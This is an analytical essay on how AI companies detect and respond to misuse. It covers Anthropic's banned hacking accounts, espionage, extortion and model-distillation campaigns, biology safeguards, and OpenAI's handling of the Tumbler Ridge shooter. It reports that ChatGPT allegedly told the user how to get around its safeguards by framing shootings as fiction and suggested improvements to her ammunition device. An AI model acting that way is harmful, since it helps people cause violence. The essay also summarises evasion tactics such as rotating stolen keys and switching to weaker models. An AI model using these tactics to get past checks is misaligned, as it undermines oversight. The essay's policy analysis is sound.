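Classifiers and logs are useful only if the company acts on what they show, and Anthropic's usual response to serious misuse is a ban. If Anthropic banned most offenders early, monitoring would prevent much of the harm and reduce the need to screen users beforehand. In 2026 Anthropic published a statistical study of accounts it had banned for hacking and a separate report on some of the most striking cases.

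### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through its automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team's investigations. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but the study covers only those whose activity it could describe in enough detail.

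Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because they added these components instead of multiplying them, someone who wrote working malware could score highly even without a known victim. A high score therefore doesn't show that an account caused damage.

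Most of the users were preparing attacks. About 560, or 67%, used Claude to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading to other computers in a network after breaking into one. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Skill affected the range of methods less than one might expect. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

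The small number of late-stage attacks could mean that Anthropic bans most attackers while they are still preparing, or that attackers do the later work by hand or with other tools. The study doesn't report how long the accounts had been active when Anthropic banned them, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The most widely reported finding was a shift towards more dangerous users. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 attackers in each half of the year, with the same mix of risk levels, and the company gets better at catching the dangerous ones.

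| | Low-risk attackers | Medium-risk or higher | Share of bans at medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in each half-year | 800 | 200 | |
| Banned in the first half | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| Banned in the second half | 80 | 100 | 56% |

Guru and colleagues also found that requests to identify valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while requests to develop malware and other attack tools fell by 12%. That fits with attackers using AI later in their operations, but the figures come from the same banned accounts, so better detection could have affected them too. Some of the rise is probably real, because models became much better at carrying out long tasks during the year, but the study can't show how much.

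### What attackers did before they lost access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda and biological research. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the older models the attackers used. That is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August.

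One of the hacking cases involves a Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, explains that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole mail from at least eight organisations, the software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

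Anthropic doesn't say when the group started using Claude or when it lost access. Microsoft (2026) observed the same hackers intercepting hotel Wi-Fi traffic from early May, which Anthropic's report also describes. If they used Claude for this from the start and Anthropic stopped them in August, they had access for at least three months, but the actual period could be shorter or longer. They spent several days analysing the drone software, so Anthropic didn't stop them within hours.

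Anthropic says that in every hacking case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. These steps did not recover the stolen data. An identity check might have slowed the group, but probably wouldn't have kept it out. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so the hackers had presumably already hidden their location, and an intelligence service can supply a convincing passport or recruit someone with a real one.

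Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a clearer timeline for an earlier espionage campaign. It says that the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Anthropic. Ten days is a long time to leave any part of such an operation running, but closing the first account without investigating further might have warned the attackers while their other accounts remained undiscovered.

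The extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. During one intrusion, the attackers stole a customer's API key for Claude and used it for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after three weeks is too late to prevent a breach that fast, but it may prevent later ones.

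Anthropic banned accounts linked to the affiliates and contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. Checking identities at sign-up would not have prevented the use of the stolen key, because it belonged to a legitimate customer who could have passed the check. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but it also interrupts the customer's software until the customer installs a new key.

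Limits on the key would have been more useful. Anthropic's access programme for cybersecurity work makes keys expire within seven days, which would have cut the three weeks to one unless the thief could steal a replacement. The company can also look for sudden changes in how a customer uses a key, though attackers can make those harder to see. A French-speaking political hacker in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with the real owners' requests.

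### A rival with thousands of accounts

The largest operation in the September report, by number of requests, was an attempt to copy Claude through distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually to make a smaller model that performs nearly as well. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba did it covertly with Claude to improve Alibaba's Qwen models.

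Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The direct harm was mostly to Anthropic, which sells access to the model Alibaba was allegedly copying. Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk, because a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this risk, but the argument is plausible because safeguards on Anthropic's servers can't control a model running on someone else's.

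After Anthropic banned a first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group, so the bans did not end the campaign.

Identity checks could have helped more here than in the other cases, because the operation needed so many accounts. If a usable false identity cost $100, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $500,000. Alibaba could afford that, but it would have to pay again after each round of bans. Recruiting thousands of people to lend their faces and documents may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

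Anthropic already targets its checks this way. When it detects signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country such as China, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. This spares most honest users the check, but Anthropic must first recognise the suspicious accounts.

The number of requests an account makes isn't always enough to identify misuse. On Alibaba's busiest day, accounts averaged about 850 exchanges each, which is a lot for one person. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary use. To catch such a network, Anthropic needs to notice what the accounts have in common. It says it tries to trace suspicious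 accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

### Why bans don't reveal the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of offenders a company catches. Anthropic knows how many it caught but not how many it missed. The 832 accounts in the study would be 83% of the total if 1,000 accounts had been misusing Claude in the same ways, but less than 1% if 100,000 had, and the study is equally consistent with both totals.

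Even a complete count of bans for hacking would omit the hackers whom nobody noticed. A rise in that count could mean more hacking or better detection.

The September cases are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because Anthropic picked them as its most notable and novel and says they are not typical. Someone whom a classifier blocks in the first minute is not notable enough to include. The typical offender may therefore do much less damage before a ban than the Russian group did, though offenders Anthropic never caught may have done more.

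OpenAI's reports have the same limitation. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, a figure that includes only networks it caught. Martin adds that Anthropic's September report analyzes individual campaigns in more detail than OpenAI's comparable reporting, but gives no broader figures for the scale of the misuse Anthropic detects.

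### How a company could measure detection

The most direct test is to hire people to imitate attackers. They would open accounts and attempt realistic attacks on computers set up for the purpose, and the staff who review alerts would not be told. If the company caught 60 of 100 testers, the detection rate for that kind of attack would probably be between 50% and 70%. Some testers should use a borrowed customer key instead of a new account, since one may be much harder to detect than the other. The main weakness is that a tester on a two-week contract may be less patient and inventive than a criminal.

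Another approach starts with real attacks that others discovered. Police may seize an extortionist's computer and find that he used Claude, or a security company may discover this while helping a victim. Anthropic could then check whether it had already flagged him. If it had flagged 10 of 40 such attackers before they harmed their victims, its timely detection rate for that group would be 25%.

This would measure real behaviour, but it would probably overstate the rate for attackers in general, because careless people are easier for both the police and Anthropic to catch. The checks would also have to happen before Anthropic deletes the logs.

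Anthropic already receives information that could help show what its own systems miss. Its *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources among the ways it learns of misuse. In the September report, Anthropic says it first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group. Publishing the share of cases that began with an outside tip would give some indication of how much those systems miss.

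A company should also measure how early it catches offenders. Suppose it eventually bans 60% of them, but on average two-thirds of the harm has already happened by then. If the banned offenders never return, monitoring averts a third of the harm from that 60%, or 20% of the total. In the earlier example, an identity check was worth having only if monitoring averted less than 20%. If some of the banned offenders do return, monitoring falls below that level and the check is worth having.

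### Who minds being banned

The September cases support the view that a ban is a weak punishment for people who can easily replace an account. Suppose someone can buy a new account for $20 and Anthropic bans him every week. Replacing his accounts costs him about $1,000 a year, which is a minor business expense. A verified security firm that would lose $100,000 of work if banned faces the same expected cost when its chance of a ban is only 1% a year, so the threat of a ban deters the firm about as much as it deters him.

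For this reason, banning a person or an organisation is more effective than banning an account, provided the company can identify them. But even a registered business can hide its owner. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI company MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to itself, apparently to collect customers' conversations for training. A company that checked only the shell's registration documents would have learned very little.

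Blocking answers may discourage a determined group more than banning it does. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, allegedly tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities and eventually gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. But Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is an example of displacement, in which a blocked offender moves to another tool that serves the same purpose. Anthropic could act on its own older model, but not on its competitor's.

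### What information sharing and prosecution add

A ban protects only the service that imposes it, so it can be more useful if the company shares what it learned. Warned victims can replace stolen passwords and shut the attacker out. Other AI companies can close the attacker's accounts on their own services. MITRE has added the 2025 espionage campaign to its public catalogue, where defenders can see which methods the group used at each stage.

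Some of this information goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published technical traces of several operations in September, such as internet addresses, which security teams can search for in their own systems. But the Russian group had used AI to monitor whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it automatically when they did, so a description of an earlier version is of little use. Knowing whom the group targets and how it first gets into their systems is more useful, because those are harder to change.

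Sharing also helps governments respond. In the week of the September report, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematically and illegally copying American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Such an accusation may embarrass a company but doesn't itself impose a penalty.

Prosecution can take away an offender's freedom and profits. Suppose Anthropic detects half of the attackers who plan to hold a hospital to ransom, the police identify a fifth of those detected, and the courts convict half of those identified. An attacker's chance of conviction is then only 5%, which is too low to deter him.

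If better evidence from Anthropic doubled the share of offenders the police identify, his chance of conviction would rise to 10%. In the earlier calculation, that was enough to deter him only if he also had to pay a programmer for the work the model would have done. Together, a ban and the risk of prosecution can therefore deter someone whom neither would deter alone.

Anthropic reports no arrests in the espionage, extortion or distillation cases. The extortion affiliates are probably the easiest to prosecute, if they live in a country whose police will act. One of them, a French speaker, exposed the address of his server and left login details where investigators could find them. Foreign courts can do little to the Russian spies while they stay in Russia.

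Alibaba is a rich, identifiable company, so a lawsuit could in theory hurt it far more than a ban. But Anthropic would have to prove that Alibaba was responsible for the accounts, persuade a court that copying a model's answers was unlawful, and collect any damages. Alibaba also does business outside China, which might make damages easier to collect.

All of this depends on companies being willing to disclose what they find. Martin quotes a warning from David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. He expected some newspapers to report that criminals had used Claude and to leave out that the public knew this only because Anthropic had investigated. He argued that companies will stop disclosing misuse if doing so brings them bad publicity and no reward. A company that looked less carefully would have fewer cases to report and might appear safer.

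## Biological research requests whose purpose cannot be established

Anthropic's September report describes five biology projects in which the company could not tell whether anyone meant harm, whereas the hackers in the same report were plainly attacking somebody. The people involved in the projects were working scientists, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

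### Five projects with innocent explanations

| Research | Who asked | Why the purpose was unclear | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a mosquito-borne virus | Virologists using a covert access platform | The researchers seemed to be civilians, but a military institute would host the work | Blocked the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution | The results could give early warning of a pandemic strain or help someone create one | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using the weakest ones |
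| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help strengthen one | Let Claude draft the whole grant application |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the compounds could incapacitate people | Let most of the work through |
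| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | The aims were largely medical, but the researcher wanted progress reports to stay vague about what the toxins were | Let most of the work through |

Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. A scientist might keep a progress report vague to hide a weapon, or to stop a rival from publishing first. Even a sincere answer about the purpose could be wrong. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

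A user's affiliation sometimes made Anthropic more suspicious. Its classifier had already blocked every request connected with the mosquito-borne virus, but the company investigated further, partly because of the link to the military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

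Anthropic also banned the accounts it investigated in the other cases. It said it banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to prove than an intention to build a weapon. But the same research in a supported country wouldn't have broken that rule.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its earlier assurance

In 2025 Anthropic could argue that biological research requests with unclear purposes mattered little, because its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards therefore concentrated on stopping novices from recreating known weapons.

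Current models can help with many complex research tasks, and Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about them. For most of these models, the tests no longer rule out serious help, but they don't show that the models would provide it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is more definite about Fable 5, saying that it outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user abilities he couldn't find anywhere else.

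Safeguards designed to stop novices don't suit expert users. The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it concerned new compounds rather than known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

Anthropic did not yet have a way to identify those users when it launched Fable 5 in June, so it sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. An update on 7 August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mostly for questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5. Users who ask them get less help but are not always refused. Opus 5, for example, drafted the poxvirus application in about an hour.

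### Why acting after the harm is too late

Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading or compensate the people it has killed, whereas a hospital can often restore files locked in a cyberattack from a backup. If an engineered outbreak caused $1 trillion of damage and the culprit owned $1 million, a court could recover at most a millionth of the loss.

A lawsuit is also unlikely to succeed, because an outbreak can look natural and the victims may never learn that anyone caused it. The threat of prison does little to deter suicidal attackers, state weapons scientists or government hackers, though liability may still make AI companies more careful.

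Monitoring is more useful here, because a biological weapon takes time to make. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation a week later may still have months to warn the authorities, whereas a company that discovers a three-hour computer intrusion the next day is too late to stop it. But a warning achieves little if the local police work for the government that runs the laboratory.

When the possible harm is irreversible, a company has good reason to refuse first and relax the refusal later. It can correct the mistake of blocking too much, as Anthropic partly did after two months, but it may not be able to undo the harm from allowing too much. In the earlier screening calculation, raising the harm from each offender to $1 billion was enough to justify very expensive checks.

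However, if the assumed disaster is large enough, that argument would justify blocking all of biology, and refusals can lead to deaths too. Suppose a restriction reduces the yearly chance of an outbreak that would kill a million people by one in a million. It saves one life a year on average. If it also delays a medicine that would save 100 lives a year by a week, the delay leads to about two deaths. If the restriction instead reduces the chance by one in 10,000, it saves 100 lives a year on average and is clearly worthwhile, but nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

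### Asking institutions to vouch for their scientists

An AI company has little basis for judging whether a stranger's virology project is sensible, but his university has already interviewed him, trained him and reviewed his experiments. The proposal by Feldman and colleagues would use this knowledge in the first of three tiers of control.

In that tier, a researcher applies through an institution, which confirms her identity, her job and why she needs the tool. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federal research funding and a good record of following the rules, and it would demand more for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. Anyone on a government sanctions list or convicted under biological weapons laws would be ineligible. An independent researcher could ask an institution to sponsor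 her, and a refusal would be a warning sign to the host.

The second tier checks what the model produces. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and the host can freeze a suspicious result until a person has reviewed it. Feldman and colleagues accept that comparison with known pathogens can't detect a truly new design.

The third tier tracks behaviour over time. One odd result might mean nothing, but repeated flags or a change in how someone uses the tool could justify a review. A slow and careful offender might still avoid detection.

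The United States already divides responsibility for dangerous pathogens in a similar way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which pathogens and toxins to control and checks the people who would handle them, while registered institutions manage daily access. Feldman and colleagues think AI companies could start their scheme through terms of service, without waiting for a new law.

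### What a university risks by vouching wrongly

The scheme depends on universities valuing their access to the tool enough to check applicants thoroughly. Suppose a thorough check costs $1,000 per applicant, one applicant in 10,000 plans serious harm, and the check catches half of these offenders. The university must then spend $20 million, on average, to stop one of them. If it would certainly lose access for missing an offender, thorough checking makes financial sense only when that access is worth more than $20 million.

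If the host would detect and trace only one case in ten, the access would have to be worth $200 million to a university to justify the checks. Few universities would value it that highly, even though stopping an offender who could do $1 billion of harm would be well worth the cost to society. The second and third tiers therefore help the first, because better detection gives universities a stronger reason to check.

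Feldman and colleagues would cut off a whole institution only for repeated failures. This weakens the deterrent, but thousands of researchers don't lose their tools because of one colleague. Hosts would also share lists of excluded people and institutions so that an offender couldn't just switch providers. A mistaken entry would then do much more damage. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host.

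A university may also become too cautious. It gains little from approving one unusual project and could lose a great deal if the project goes wrong, so administrators might refuse a scientist whom other experts in her field would trust.

OpenAI's contract adds a financial risk. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have controls against misuse by insiders, appoint someone to oversee access, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone uses its access in breach of the terms, the organisation must also cover the cost of third parties' claims against OpenAI, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. This puts the organisation's own money at stake only if victims can bring a successful claim. The reporting duty may be harder to enforce, because reporting misuse gives OpenAI a reason to suspend the organisation's access.

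Universities vary in how well they supervise research, so a host also needs some reason to trust the supervision itself. In August, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed strengthening the biosafety committees on which vouching would partly rely (*Request for Comment*, 2026). According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), each institution it supports would have to promise in writing to follow the new policy and disclose its procedures. NIH would have to approve this assurance, which would last four years. The draft covers only laboratory work at institutions with NIH support, but an AI company could treat an approved assurance as one sign that an institution is trustworthy.

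### When the institution is the concern

Vouching works best against people whom no serious institution would employ. A letter from an established laboratory might distinguish legitimate users from lone attackers as well as the professional credential in the cybersecurity example, which 60% of legitimate users but only 2% of attackers could show. But if 95% of scientists in a state weapons programme can get such a letter, compared with 60% of legitimate users, then a letter raises the odds that its sender works for such a programme by a factor of about 1.6.

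Anthropic's cases present a similar difficulty. The bird flu researcher was already affiliated with a credible institution, and the venom and toxin researchers worked in state-supported programmes. Their employers could presumably have confirmed their names, jobs and projects without resolving Anthropic's doubts. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme is not a complete defence against a government that can set up a front institution.

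Anthropic's refusal to serve whole countries is a blunt answer to this problem. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Like the June order against foreign nationals, the rule therefore excludes mostly harmless people, and determined users can get around it.

A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) draws the same distinction between offenders. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. AI companies can help by telling governments what they see, since researchers sometimes reveal more to a chatbot than to the outside world. A government could then use diplomacy or sanctions, but it would need to be careful, because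 wrongly linking a scientist to a weapons programme could put that person in danger.

### Lost research and unequal access

Scientists object that these restrictions also block work that prevents disease. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks from its author's own experience whether a model could recognise a good intention. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that Fable 5's safeguards had interrupted harmless requests, sometimes mid-task. The losses could be serious. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom, and the venom project in Anthropic's report might have had an equally useful result.

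Feldman and colleagues reply that one more approval is a small burden for scientists who already need permission for grants and experiments. They add that few people without an institution could test a design in a laboratory anyway. This is a fair answer for a virologist at a large university, but less convincing for a scientist in a poorer country whose laboratory has no biosafety committee that an American company would recognise. She may be closer to the next outbreak than anyone at a well-funded university, and relying on a foreign sponsor would make her work depend on that sponsor's goodwill.

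The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* takes a middle position. It argues that the risk of misuse makes safeguards and monitoring essential but is not a reason to stop the research.

To reduce the losses, Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified access for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that the company was working with the US government to build access to its Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants.

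OpenAI released a separate model for this work to vetted organisations in April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September. The company pays the access costs of vetted developers working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

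These programmes suit large organisations. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause considerable difficulty for researchers doing beneficial work, but it offers the programme only to selected institutions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* restricts the academic plan to laboratories at US universities, while others need a business or enterprise agreement. A company that wanted to include researchers in poorer countries could accept other evidence, such as a record of published work or a reference from a public health agency, and pay for the extra checking.

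### Checks on orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design from an AI model can't infect anybody until someone turns it into physical material. Laboratories often order the DNA from a specialist supplier, which can provide a second check by screening both the customer and the sequence.

Since 2010, US guidance has recommended that DNA suppliers check both orders and customers, but it was voluntary. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who represented the FBI during the drafting, recalls that officials asked what people were ordering and why, but did much less work on intent because their expertise was mostly in biology. DNA suppliers thus have the same difficulty as AI companies in establishing a customer's purpose. A 2024 framework, which the government tied to federal research funding, asked suppliers to compare orders with databases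 of worrying sequences and verify customers' identities.

Rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening were still changing in late 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises organisations to prepare for a new national policy before its procurement deadlines arrive. Procurement rules can push suppliers to check their customers, but they are weaker than a law that binds every supplier, because a private buyer may still find a supplier that doesn't check. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's response to the five cases, Gounder (2026) criticises the gaps in DNA screening and points out that no law required Anthropic to block the requests.

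Restrictions on research funding have a similar limit. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) reports that the US government has adopted a policy barring federal support for certain dangerous experiments that alter pathogens. A privately funded or foreign laboratory doesn't need that support.

Two imperfect checks can be much better than one. If an AI company stops half of all offenders and DNA suppliers independently stop half of the rest, only a quarter get through. But the checks are unlikely to be independent when both rely on institutional affiliation. A lone attacker with no laboratory may fail both, while a scientist in a state programme may pass both with the same letter from his institute, or avoid the supplier because the institute makes its own DNA.

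## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision not to call police

Anthropic told governments about one of the biology platforms it banned, although it couldn't establish what the scientists intended. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user after its systems flagged her conversations about gun violence. It closed her account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself.

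She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

### Who decided, and on what grounds

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The victims' allegations come from lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The two sides agree that an automated system found the account and that people then reviewed it, but they disagree about what happened next.

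| June 2025 | What OpenAI has stated | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Staff found no "credible and imminent planning" | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police |
| Decision | The case fell short of the threshold for referral | The team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators |

The plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision not to call police, and that chief executive Sam Altman approved it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. He didn't say in that statement whether any of the investigators wanted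 to call the police.

If the plaintiffs are right, the wrong people made the decision, whereas if OpenAI is right, its staff applied a rule that was too strict for this case. Either way, the automated system had flagged the shooter from among hundreds of millions of users eight months before the attack, and employees had read what she wrote.

### What the ban achieved

Banning a hacker's account can make the crime harder, but an AI company can't take away a would-be school shooter's gun. Detecting a would-be shooter therefore has little value unless the company tells someone who can intervene, such as the police.

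OpenAI detected and banned Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account, but its system for spotting returning offenders missed the second one she opened. O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The second failure may have mattered a lot. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles about her conversations that the American magazine *Mother Jones* published in the autumn. ChatGPT reportedly advised her that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and later suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. The November article relied on unnamed sources.

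### The threshold for a referral

In June 2025 OpenAI looked for a threat that was both credible and imminent. The imminence test suits an emergency, when officers have to reach a house within the hour, but works much less well for an attack planned over many months. The shooting was eight months away, so reviewers could have applied the test correctly and still missed the shooter.

OpenAI later relaxed the test. Advised by specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, it recognised that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that under the new criteria the company would refer to police the account it had banned in June.

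She also wrote that this work with the specialists had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably started revising its criteria before the attack. It could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones, provided it still had the conversations. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Re-examining old cases would be a cheap precaution whenever a company lowers its threshold, because the company has already found the accounts and paid people to read the conversations.

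The letter promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems should be. Altman apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police.

### How many alerts would be real

Reporting everyone a company's systems flag would cause trouble because the base rate of users planning violence is so low. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, about as many as OpenAI says it has each week, and one in a million is planning violence. The figures in this example are illustrative.

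The service then has 1,200 users who are planning violence. A system that catches 90% of them flags 1,080. If it also wrongly flags 0.01% of the other users, it produces about 120,000 false alerts, so fewer than 1% of flagged users are planning violence.

Human reviewers can improve on this by reading the surrounding conversation. They may find that a user who asked how a gunman would enter a school is writing a novel, or that he has mentioned his own school by name. Reading 121,000 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford.

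The results then depend on how readily the reviewers refer people. Suppose they refer 80% of the real planners and 1% of the others under a strict threshold, and 95% and 5% under a looser one.

| Policy | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every alert | 1,080 | 120,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict threshold | 864 | 1,200 | 42% |
| Looser threshold | 1,026 | 6,000 | 15% |

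Mistaken referrals to the police can do harm. Van Dort points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that police can startle people when they arrive, which can lead to a dangerous confrontation. A teenager who told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they frightened him might also stop asking anyone for help.

Let *g* be the probability that a flagged user is really planning an attack, *r* the chance that a referral prevents it, *H* the average harm it would do, and *x* the cost of referring an innocent person. A referral is worth making if

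*g* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *g*) × *x*

Suppose the police would prevent one in five planned attacks, a wrong referral costs $10,000, and the average planner would do $1 million of harm. That average is far below the harm of a school shooting because most plans come to nothing. The company should then refer anyone with more than about a 5% chance of planning an attack. The chance is well below 5% for raw alerts and far above it for cases that pass the strict review.

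Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 162 planners and 4,800 other people, so only about 3% of the additional referrals are real. That is too few to justify them if the average harm is $1 million, even though the looser threshold's overall rate of 15% also looks acceptable. The additional referrals would be worth making if the average harm were $2 million, so people who disagree only about the size of the harm can reasonably choose different thresholds.

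The chance of prevention, *r*, also depends on how many referrals the police receive. If they receive 121,000, they can't visit everyone and may overlook the few people who pose a real threat. This is a familiar problem with banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

### The lawsuits and the sealed conversations

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit later in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By November the total had reached 41, including a suit by the local school district.

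Besides damages, the plaintiffs seek identity checks and mandatory referral of dangerous users to the police. An identity check at sign-up might have stopped Van Rootselaar from opening a second account, though it wouldn't have revealed what she intended. OpenAI found that account once it knew her name, which suggests that a verified name would have helped.

At the earlier estimate of $18.67 per user, checking 1.2 billion people for this purpose would cost about $22 billion. Checking only the 121,000 users the system flags would cost about $2.3 million, and the company could compare their names with the names of users it had already banned. This cheaper check fails if the returning user disguises her requests well enough to avoid a second flag or borrows someone else's account.

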